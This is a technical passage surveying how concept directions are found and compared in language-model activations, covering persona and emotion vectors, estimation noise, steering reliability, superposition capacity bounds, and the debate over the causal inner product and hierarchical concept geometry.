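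Scherbakov and colleagues object to Anthropic's method of extracting emotion vectors by contrasting each emotion with the average of all the others. They argue that a vector for calm extracted this way mostly measures pleasant versus unpleasant, because most of the other emotions are unpleasant. The vector would also change if someone added more emotions to the list. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore assign directions only to pairs of opposites, such as warmth versus coldness. By the same reasoning, the cosine between calm and honesty is undefined until each has a named opposite.

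### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies difference-in-means to text that the model writes itself. The method takes a character trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), and a description of it, then generates system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that encourage the trait or its opposite. The model answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the average activation over the tokens of answers that show the trait minus the average over the tokens of answers that do not.

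In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to models that can continue a text but have not been trained to follow system prompts. They replaced the instruction with a description of a character named Alex and had the model continue a hypothetical situation. A second model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed both thresholds. Without this filter, failed attempts to act out the trait would enter the averages.

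Unlike the matched-stories method, this one records the model's activations while the model is producing the behaviour. But the two sets of answers follow different instructions, so the vector may also partly reflect those instructions.

### How to tell whether a direction is well estimated

Scherbakov and colleagues found that projecting new texts onto the direction to see whether it separates the two poles is too easy a test. They also extracted each direction twice from independent samples of stories and measured the cosine between the two estimates. The ranges below cover the medians of three models.

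| Stories per pole | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (halves of the full set) | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

A direction estimated from 8 stories per pole already sorts new stories well, but a direction estimated from a second sample of that size is more than 60 degrees away from the first. The last row shows *split-half agreement*, the cosine between directions estimated from separate halves of the data.

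A simple model accounts for these figures. Suppose each estimate is the true difference v plus random noise, and with n stories per pole the squared length of the noise is r/n times that of v. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal to v and to each other. The dot product of two estimates is then about ‖v‖², and each estimate has a squared length of about ‖v‖²(1 + r/n). Their cosine is therefore

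1 / (1 + r/n).

The cosines at 8 stories imply that r is between about 9 and 12.5. With those values, the formula predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, which matches the table. Sorting is easier than finding the direction because, although the noise at 8 stories is longer than v, it is spread over thousands of dimensions, so little of it lines up with the ways new stories differ.

At 500 stories the formula predicts a cosine of about 0.98, but the measured values are 0.994 to 0.995. They are higher because the two halves of the full set kept matched stories together, so whatever the two versions of a story shared cancelled out. The smaller samples drew stories for each pole separately. For matched stories, the published cosines imply an r of only 2.5 to 3, so matching helps about as much as using four times as many stories.

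A concept's direction needs more data to converge when its two poles use similar words. "Truthfulness versus lying", "loyalty versus betrayal" and "egoism versus altruism" were among the slowest 5 per cent of pairs to converge in all three models.

High split-half agreement rules out sampling noise but not a bias that both halves share. When the researchers extracted directions separately from the stories written by each of the two language models, the median cosine between them was about 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees. The angle between halves of the mixed set was about 6 degrees. Each direction still separated the other writer's stories almost perfectly. A cosine computed from one writer's stories can therefore be very precise and still partly reflect how that writer portrays the concept. Noise and shared bias also affect the cosine between two different concepts.

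### Directional agreement

An average can also be precise even when the individual differences δᵢ vary widely in direction. Braun measures this variation with *directional agreement*, the mean cosine between each δᵢ and their average v. (Scherbakov and colleagues use the same phrase for a different quantity, the cosine between estimates from separate sets of stories.) In the warm and cold example, the four cosines are 0.996, 0.92, 1 and 0.6, so directional agreement is 0.88.

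Directional agreement depends on the pairing even though v does not. If the researcher had paired (9, 6) with (5, 3), (9, 4) with (5, 1), (5, 6) with (1, 3) and (5, 4) with (1, 1), every difference would have been (4, 3) and directional agreement would have been 1. Comparing directional agreement across datasets only makes sense if they all form their pairs the same way.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used it to study why steering often fails. They extracted directions for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each pair used the same question twice, once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. Steering worked on average, but it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions (3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour). Behaviours with higher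 directional agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. This may be because when a question's own difference points away from the average, adding the average has little effect or the opposite of the intended effect. The evidence is a correlation across multiple-choice datasets in one model, so it does not establish that explanation.

Collecting more data does not raise low directional agreement. In the noise model above, a single difference has a cosine of 1/√(1 + r) with the true v. A directional agreement of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 24, yet two halves of 500 pairs each would still agree at 0.95. The average would be well estimated but would describe few individual texts. For Feature Stories, an r of 2.5 to 3 implies that a typical matched pair's difference has a cosine of about 0.5 with its concept's direction.

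Successful steering also does not identify one correct direction. Braun and colleagues extracted vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format steered clearly better than the others. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because vectors from repeated samples of a similar size within one format had cosines above 0.99. When Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats, the average cosines in Qwen3-8B were between 0.92 and 0.97. One likely reason these were higher is that Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over hundreds of story tokens, whereas Braun and colleagues used a single token next to the text that changed.

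Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly found that persona vectors from the earliest usable stage of a model's training could steer the finished model, even though their cosine with vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. An overlap of that size may be enough to change the output. Two laboratories could therefore steer a model towards the same trait with different vectors, and report different angles between that trait and any other.

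## The case that concepts are stored nearly independently

A layer with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, holds at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. A model probably needs far more concepts than that to continue any text on the internet, from French verb endings to individual footballers. If each concept has a direction, some directions must overlap, and overlap distorts what later layers can read. A model that predicts text well should therefore keep the overlaps small. Here, "nearly independent" means that the directions are nearly orthogonal, which lets later layers read each concept with little interference from the others.

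### Room for extra directions

For any fixed limit μ on the cosines, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d, and Garg and colleagues give a short proof. Set every coordinate of m vectors to +1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin. Each vector then has length 1, and the cosine between two of them is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such averages stray from zero, the chance that one cosine exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them exceeds μ is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). Whenever that is less than 1, some outcome of the coin tosses keeps every pair within the limit. This works for any m up to

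e^(dμ²/4).

The number of directions that fit rises steeply with the overlap allowed. For d = 4,096, a cosine similarity limit of 0.1 allows about 28,000 directions, and a limit of 0.2 allows about 6 × 10¹⁷. At 0.05 the formula gives only 13, fewer than the 4,096 orthogonal directions that fit with no overlap.

Under the Welch bound, the largest cosine between any two of m directions in d dimensions is at least √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))) in absolute value. When m is much larger than d, this minimum is close to 1/√d, the chance level. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, any set of a million directions includes a pair whose cosine is at least about 0.0156 in absolute value. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this bound and others like it.

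### The toy models of 2022

Researchers had speculated about superposition for some time before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in small networks. Each network received a list x of made-up feature strengths, compressed it into fewer numbers, and tried to reconstruct it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the features' representation vectors, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers varied how often each feature was zero. With two dimensions and five features that were never zero, the network represented the two most important features in orthogonal directions and did not represent the other three. When features were zero 80 per cent of the time, it represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the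 corners of a pentagon.

The behaviour comes from a trade-off that is easiest to see without the ReLU. For equally important features with representation vectors a₁, a₂, …, training then in effect minimises

Σᵢ (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from overlap, or *interference*. Suppose a plane already holds two features, stored as orthogonal vectors of length 1. Leaving out a third feature adds 1 to the loss. Storing it as a vector of length s adds (1 − s²)² + 2s², which equals 1 + s⁴ and is always worse. A linear network therefore never stores more features than it has dimensions.

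Sparse features can share a dimension with little error if a ReLU removes negative interference. Shi and colleagues work through an example in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and each is present independently with probability p. If only one is present, its own reading is correct and the other's is negative, so the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. The network fails only when both are present and cancel, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

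Elhage and colleagues found that these toy models settled on pairs of features with opposite directions over a wide range of sparsity, even with 400 features and 30 dimensions. The two features in a pair have a cosine of −1, and each is orthogonal to most other features. Superposition in these models therefore often did not make every pair of features nearly orthogonal.

They also linked features so that some always appeared together and others never did.

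| Features | Dimensions | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, each pair always present together | 2 | Orthogonal within each pair |
| Two sets of ten, each set always present together | 10 | Nearly orthogonal within each set |
| Three pairs, each pair always present together | 2 | Side by side within each pair |
| The same three pairs, present more often | 2 | Each pair merged into one direction |
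| Two pairs, never present together within a pair | 2 | Opposite within each pair |

The best toy-model evidence for near-independence is that features that appear together got orthogonal directions whenever the model had room. Overlap between such features would cause the most interference, since both are active at once. By this reasoning, warmth and empathy should be orthogonal if the model has room, because they usually occur together. But Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalises from toy models to real networks.

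*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) adds indirect evidence from real language models. The squared cosine between random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so if overlap is the main source of error, a model's loss should fall roughly in proportion to 1/d as its width d increases. Measured losses do seem to follow a power law with an exponent of about 1. Shi and colleagues accept the fit but consider the mechanism unproven.

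### From overlap to reading error

How small do the overlaps have to be? Suppose every representation vector has length 1, every cosine is smaller than μ in size, and a text activates at most k concepts with strengths between −1 and 1. The simplest way to read concept i is to take the dot product of the activation with aᵢ:

aᵢ · f = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ).

The first term is the correct answer and the sum is the error. At most k of its terms are non-zero, and each is smaller than μ, so

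error < kμ.

Suppose a model has d = 4,096 dimensions and k = 50 active concepts. If μ, the largest cosine similarity between any two concept directions, is 0.016, about the lowest value the Welch bound permits, the error could be as large as 50 × 0.016 = 0.8. An absent concept could then read as 0.8 and a fully present one as 0.2. Above about 64 active concepts (√d), the error bound exceeds 1 and no longer provides a useful guarantee.

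That worst case requires all 50 overlaps to have the same sign. If the signs are random, most of the error cancels, and its typical size is √50 × 0.016, or about 0.11. Interference then looks much less serious for near-orthogonal storage than in the worst case, where the error is 0.8.

But treating the signs of the errors as random assumes that concepts which occur together don't tend to push a reading the same way. A letter of condolence activates grief, sympathy and tenderness at once, and if their directions all have positive cosines with warmth, their errors add up. Ten active concepts, each with a cosine of 0.16 with warmth, would add 1.6 to a reading that should run from 0 to 1. If a model read concepts by plain projection, training would strongly favour directions that avoid such errors.

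### How many concepts a layer can hold

The bound kμ covers one way of reading. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a model needs if it may choose any representation vectors and any probe vectors, and if every combination of k active concepts must be readable to within an error ε. They prove that a number of dimensions of order

k² log m

is enough for m concepts, and that a number of order (k² / log k) × log(m/k) is necessary when k is small enough relative to m. The two nearly match. Since m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of concepts a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width. The number that can be active at once grows only with roughly the square root of the width.

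The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough combines the two calculations above. Setting kμ = ε gives μ = ε/k, and coin-toss vectors achieve this once d reaches about 4k² log m / ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of probes. Garg and colleagues put the dot product of every probe vector with every representation vector into an m × m grid. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, so that each probe detects its own concept. The other entries are interference. The vectors have d coordinates, so the grid's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a grid of low rank with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Applied to every sufficiently large group of concepts, it implies that each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, then implies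 that there are enough of these pairs for at least 2k concepts to interfere with the same probe. At least k of them interfere in the same direction, so a text that activates those k shifts the probe's reading by more than ε from the correct value.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove this limit. Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for deciding whether each concept is present or absent. This matters because a neuron in the next layer computes its output with this kind of weighted sum, bias and non-linear function. By contrast, compressed sensing, a more elaborate decoding method that searches for the sparsest set of concepts that fits an activation, needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. For a million concepts with 50 active, that is about 500 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 35,000 for k² log m.

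In 4,096 dimensions, with a million concepts and a permitted error of 0.5, the coin-toss construction guarantees correct readings for at most four active concepts. Yet if 50 concepts were active at full strength and their overlaps had random signs, only about three in a million absent concepts would have readings above 0.5. The theorem covers every possible combination of concepts, including ones that no text contains, so we can infer little from it about how many concepts a trained model handles well on ordinary text.

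Nor does the theorem require representation vectors to be nearly orthogonal to each other. Garg and colleagues even construct a case in which all of them are nearly parallel. Near-orthogonality returns if the vectors have to be short. Suppose no representation or probe vector is longer than γ. As the permitted error shrinks towards zero, the cosine between two representation vectors can be at most

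√(1 − 1/γ⁴).

At γ = 1 the limit is zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the representation vector for warmth was (4, 3) and its probe was (4, −3)/7. Rescaled to equal lengths, each is 1.89 long, and the formula gives 0.96, which is the cosine between warmth and empathy in that example. Longer probe vectors amplify any noise in the activation, so shorter ones are better when activations are noisy. But the limit rises quickly with length, and vectors only 10 per cent longer than the minimum allow a cosine of 0.56.

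### How training might produce right angles

Capacity theorems show that nearly independent arrangements of concepts exist, but not whether training finds them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) propose a mechanism in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their model, text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts, and a graph records which of them depend on each other. A prompt such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some concepts, such as royalty, and leaves others, such as gender, for the next word to settle.

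Take two concepts that the graph separates, perhaps gender and formality. Learning that the prompt is formal should not change the odds of "queen" against "king". At the last layer, the log of those odds is f · (u(queen) − u(king)), where f is the activation and u gives each word's output vector. If f becomes f′ once the prompt reveals its formality, then

(f′ − f) · (u(queen) − u(king)) = 0.

The activation change that represents formality is therefore orthogonal to the output direction for gender. The capacity theorems have a similar requirement, which also relates one concept's representation vector to another's probe vector. The two concepts' output directions are also orthogonal only if each concept's direction in the activations matches its direction among the output vectors.

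Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, encourages this match. Suppose training only minimised e^(−p·q), which makes the dot product of two vectors p and q large. Each step adds a little of q to p and a little of p to q. With small steps, the sum p + q grows and the difference p − q shrinks, so the two vectors turn towards each other.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between directions for the same concept was 0.97 to 0.99. Directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, even when the graph linked those concepts. In Llama 2, output directions for 27 concepts, such as male to female and singular to plural, were also nearly orthogonal. These results use the ordinary inner product, not the causal one.

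Jiang and colleagues name two conditions of their proof that may fail in real models. First, each word must reveal the value of every concept, but "monarch" doesn't reveal gender. Second, the directions in activations and outputs must match, but their measurements suggest that this holds only weakly in Llama 2. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words and compared the change in activation with the change in output vectors. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for others. Although the comparison is crude, both averages are far below the value of 1 that the proof requires.

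The simulations also favor the theory more than real language does. They had as many dimensions as concepts, so nothing forced any directions to overlap. The probability of each concept, given the ones it depended on, always lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so no concept came close to implying another. When some combinations of concepts never occurred, as in real text, the match in a 12-concept simulation fell to 0.70. The finding that linked concepts still get orthogonal directions therefore comes from concepts that were fairly weakly linked, and it may not extend to a pair like warmth and empathy.

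### Related concepts

Most of this argument is about pairs of concepts in general, and most pairs are barely related. A penalty on total interference does not determine which concepts overlap. For m directions of length 1 in d dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a minimum of m(m − d)/d for the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of different directions. Directions spread evenly through the space can reach this minimum. So can 102,400 concepts in 4,096 bundles of 25, where concepts in the same bundle share a direction and different bundles are at right angles. Almost every pair is then orthogonal, but each concept has the same direction as 24 others.

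A useful model would have to keep related concepts distinguishable, but it could still give them very similar directions without raising the total. Looking at each concept's nearest neighbour would reveal the difference. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures superposition by averaging each direction's largest absolute cosine with any other. On this measure, the bundles would score 1, while the same number of random directions would score about 0.07.

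Whether training pulls related concepts together depends on whether their overlap does harm. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the made-up features of the 2022 toy models with real words. Their networks compressed and reconstructed lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. "December" and "Christmas", for example, often occur together, so their directions overlapped, and the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages containing it. The months formed a circle in which no two were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect).

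These overlaps were strongest when there were few dimensions. Words formed clear clusters by meaning in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800. Adding weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, restored the clustering at 800. Filtering out interference requires each word's direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of words, 10,000. Reconstructing words from their shared patterns requires that total to be only about the number of dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours overlap between related words, even though interference favours separating them.

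Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features become orthogonal when a network has enough dimensions, and Prieto and colleagues saw the same change as they widened their networks. In both studies, related features overlapped when dimensions were scarce. This is a problem for the case for near-independence, which assumes that models have far more concepts than dimensions. The more severe that shortage is, the more we should expect related concepts to share directions. We don't know how severe it is in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and a network that only reconstructs lists of words provides limited evidence.

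*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why concepts might share dimensions. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share them because the two almost never appear in the same text, so the overlap is harmless. The days of the week might share a plane because the model uses their order. In one illustration, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair, while heads and tails lie on a separate axis at right angles to that plane. In a model organised this way, families of concepts would be nearly independent of each other, even though the concepts within each family would be strongly dependent.

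The measured cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B does not refute near-independence even for that pair, because the overlap could come from the stories used to find the directions. Suppose the model's vectors for warmth and empathy were exactly orthogonal and equally long, but the stories for each concept also shifted the other by a fraction r of the main shift. The two difference-in-means directions would then have a cosine of 2r / (1 + r²), which reaches 0.943 when r is about 0.71. Stories about warm people could easily raise empathy that much.

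## Orthogonality under the causal inner product

The capacity arguments imply that most concept directions should be nearly orthogonal, but not which ones. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) claim in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that two concepts have orthogonal directions, under an inner product that suits the model, if each can vary freely in the output whatever the value of the other.

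### Two vectors for each concept

The theory concerns only the final activation f and the output vector u of each word, which Park and colleagues call the word's *unembedding vector*. They define a concept by *counterfactual pairs*, pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because the output cannot switch to both languages at once.

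Each concept then has two vectors. The probe vector b is the direction shared by differences such as u(queen) − u(king), whose dot product with f gives the log odds of "queen" against "king". The steering vector a is a change to f that raises those log odds but leaves separable concepts alone. Adding a to f changes the log odds of "roi" against "king" by a · (u(roi) − u(king)), so the steering vector for gender has to satisfy

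a(gender) · b(gender) > 0 and a(gender) · b(language) = 0.

Suppose the unembedding vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (4, 3) for "queen", (3, 4) for "roi" and (7, 7) for "reine". The probe vectors are (4, 3) for gender and (3, 4) for language, with a cosine of 0.96. Adding (4, 3) to the activation would raise the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 25 and those of "roi" against "king" by 24. Adding (4, −3) instead would raise the log odds of "queen" by 7 and leave those of "roi" unchanged. The warmth and empathy example used the same two vectors in opposite roles. Here (4, 3) is the probe for the concept, and adding (4, −3) changes the concept.

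### An inner product from the vocabulary

The ordinary angle between two probe vectors depends on coordinates that training does not fix, so Park and colleagues replace the dot product with ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. Setting M to the identity matrix gives the ordinary dot product. They call ⟨·, ·⟩ a *causal inner product* if ⟨b(W), b(Z)⟩ = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z.

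Such a product would connect probing with steering. The vector Mb(W) has a dot product of zero with the probe vector of every concept separable from W, and a positive one with b(W) itself. Those are the two requirements for a steering vector, so if there are enough separable concepts to leave only one candidate,

a(W) = Mb(W).

Researchers could then compute steering vectors from word pairs, without having to find prompts that differ in gender and nothing else.

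To find M, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the model's vocabulary. For example, knowing that a word picked at random from the vocabulary is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption might fail for running text, since French texts could happen to be mostly about men.

Suppose there are d mutually separable concepts, and put their probe vectors, scaled to length 1 under the new product, into the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality means that GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The steering vectors of concepts i and j are Mbᵢ and Mbⱼ, and the covariance of their dot products with a random word's u is bᵢᵀMΣMbⱼ. By assumption this is zero whenever i and j differ. If each of these dot products also has a variance of 1, then GᵀMΣMG = I, and substituting MG = (Gᵀ)⁻¹ gives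 Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹. The causal inner product is therefore

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀΣ⁻¹y.

The equal variances are a convenience. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing one set of variances over another.

Measuring angles this way is equivalent to *whitening* the vocabulary and then using the ordinary dot product. Whitening multiplies every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the words a variance of 1 in every direction. In the four-word example, Σ has 6.25 on its diagonal and 6 elsewhere. Multiplying (4, 3) by Σ⁻¹ gives a multiple of (4, −3), the steering vector found above, and the causal inner product of gender and language is zero. After whitening, the four words are the corners of a square.

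### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. Most were grammatical, such as singular to plural. The others included male to female, country to capital, lower to upper case, common to rare words, and four language pairs.

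They first checked whether each concept has a direction. They left out one word pair at a time, computed the direction from the remaining pairs, and projected the left-out pair's difference onto it. For every concept except thing to part ("bus" to "seats"), the left-out differences lined up with the direction far better than differences between random words did.

Under the causal inner product, most pairs of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal, and those that overlapped represented plausibly related concepts. The ten verb concepts overlapped with each other, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns.

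Some of the overlap between language pairs arises because the pairs share a language. If English, French and German had orthogonal vectors of equal length, English-to-French and French-to-German would have a cosine of −0.5, because the French vector is added in one and subtracted in the other. Under the causal inner product, English-to-French overlapped with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, but hardly at all with German-to-Spanish. Under the ordinary dot product, English-to-French had low values with all three.

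The ordinary dot product did surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, as Jiang and colleagues also found. Its clearest failure was the common-to-rare concept, whose direction overlapped with those of many concepts that should be separable from it. In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, the causal inner product still captured meaning but the ordinary dot product did not, possibly because Gemma uses the same vectors for input words and for predicting output words.

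The probing test used text that had not been used to find the directions. The French-to-Spanish probe vector separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male-to-female vector did not. For steering, the researchers computed Σ⁻¹b for each concept and added it to the final activation for prompts such as "Long live the". The gender vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing that of "King" relative to "king". When added at sufficient strength, it made "queen" the most likely next word.

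The steering result follows from the angles, though, so it isn't independent evidence for them. At the last layer, adding αΣ⁻¹b changes the log odds between two words by exactly α times the causal inner product of b with the difference between the words' vectors, whatever the prompt. Steering along the gender direction leaves the log odds between "King" and "king" unchanged because gender and capitalisation are orthogonal under this product, as the table of angles already showed.

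### Animals, mammals and birds

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no opposite and therefore no counterfactual pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) defines such a concept by the set of words that belong to it. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word. The paper also requires that adding the steering vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words, or of "cat" and "dog".

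After whitening, a concept's probe and steering vectors point the same way, so one vector ℓ can serve as both. If adding ℓ(animal) leaves the odds of "cat" against "dog" unchanged, both words must have the same dot product with ℓ(animal). The same is true of every other animal word, and with a suitable choice of origin, all non-animal words have a dot product of zero. This gives the vector a definite length as well as a direction, so it is meaningful to subtract one concept's vector from another's.

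The difference ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) separates mammals from other animals. Adding ℓ(animal) must not affect that distinction, so

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

By the same reasoning, ℓ(animal) is orthogonal to ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal).

Related concepts therefore need not be orthogonal under this theory. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" each equal the vector for "animal" plus a part orthogonal to it. If the "animal" vector has length 3 and the two added parts have length 4 and are orthogonal to each other, the cosine is 0.6 between "animal" and "mammal" and 0.36 between "mammal" and "bird". A researcher who compared only these vectors would call the concepts entangled in angle, although the model could still adjust each level of the hierarchy without disturbing the other.

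Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each noun category, they estimated a vector from 70 per cent of the words. The projections of the held-out words onto this vector were close to the predicted value, and those of random words were close to zero. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words' projections also fell to about zero, so the category vectors depend on what the words mean.

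They also added the vector for a broad contrast and measured the change in log odds for word pairs at that level and at a lower one.

| Contrast added | Change at that level | Lower-level contrast | Change at lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

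The averages in the last column are close to zero, as predicted. But the figures after the ± are standard deviations across word pairs, and a shift of 1.22 in log odds multiplies the odds by about 3.4. Pushing the model from plants towards animals barely changes the log odds between mammal and reptile words on average, but it often changes the odds for a particular mammal-reptile pair considerably.

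Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, but not when the researchers centred the vectors without whitening them. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

### Made-up categories pass the same tests

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these findings result mostly from whitening and high dimensions. They ran the original code on two new sets of words. The first had emotion words sorted under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, and the second had five nonsense categories, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

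Both sets gave much the same results as the animals. Words for joy were centred near zero along the sadness direction, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values. The nonsense categories also looked orthogonal. They formed a *simplex*, a shape with one corner per category (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four), as Park and colleagues had found for kinds of animal. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions almost never falls within the shape spanned by a few others, so simplices are to be expected. Even an untrained model's random unembedding vectors, once whitened, gave orthogonal animal concepts and simplices.

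The critics explain this with a model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. Whitening can then make all six token vectors orthogonal, whatever they were before. Give each length 1, and invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a category "rube" that contains d, e and f. Each blegg is also a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) or a "blip" (c). The vectors that fit Park's definition are

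ℓ(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3, ℓ(rube) = (d + e + f)/3, ℓ(lant) = a and ℓ(nant) = b.

The predictions for hierarchies now hold exactly:

- ℓ(blegg) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- ℓ(blegg) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(nant)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (ℓ(blegg) − ℓ(rube)) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(nant)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The critics' version uses the sum a + b + c instead of the average, which would make the first product 1 − 3 = −2. Using the average fixes the example without affecting their point. Nobody has trained the model to distinguish bleggs from rubes, and any other way of sorting the six tokens would work equally well.

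Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors orthogonal. Gemma-2B, for example, has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. The critics argue that whitening still makes most of the vectors nearly orthogonal, and a short calculation supports them. When whitened vectors have a variance of 1 in each of d directions, their squared dot product, averaged over all pairs, is exactly d. If all the vectors have about the same length, that length is about √d, so the average squared cosine is about d/d² = 1/d, the same as for random vectors. Whitening therefore reduces the typical overlap between tokens to chance level whatever the model has learned, and only the pattern of exceptions can carry information about meaning.

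The four-word example has the same weakness. Whitening turned "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" into a square, but it would do the same to any parallelogram, whatever the angle between its sides.

### Park's reply and the new controls

Park pointed out in a comment on the critics' first post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, that they had plotted joy and sadness without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between the vectors for joy and sadness. This is about ten times the chance level in 2,048 dimensions, so the two are not orthogonal.

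But joy and sadness are not opposed either. According to the critics, Park and colleagues also argued by email that the two are causally separable, since some contexts should make both more likely, and that there is no reason to expect a negative cosine. If they are separable, though, the cosine should be zero, not 0.22. The hierarchy theory explains this better, because joy and sadness are both emotions and would share that part of their vectors. It does not resolve the critics' practical worry that, if opposites do not point in opposite directions, subtracting the sadness vector is not a way to make text more joyful.

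Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and added several to the next version of the paper. The table gives results from the tests that measure the cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference.

| Vectors | Estimated from all words | Estimated from separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real categories | near 0 | near 0 |
| Real child, randomly chosen parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |
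| Shuffled unembedding vectors | near 0 | around −0.2 |

Lee and colleagues consider the random-parent baseline largely trivial. A child's vector c and an unrelated vector r are nearly orthogonal, so (c − r) · r is roughly −‖r‖², which is negative for any r. If c and r have equal lengths, the cosine between c − r and r is about −0.71. The baseline would be the same whether or not real hierarchies were special.

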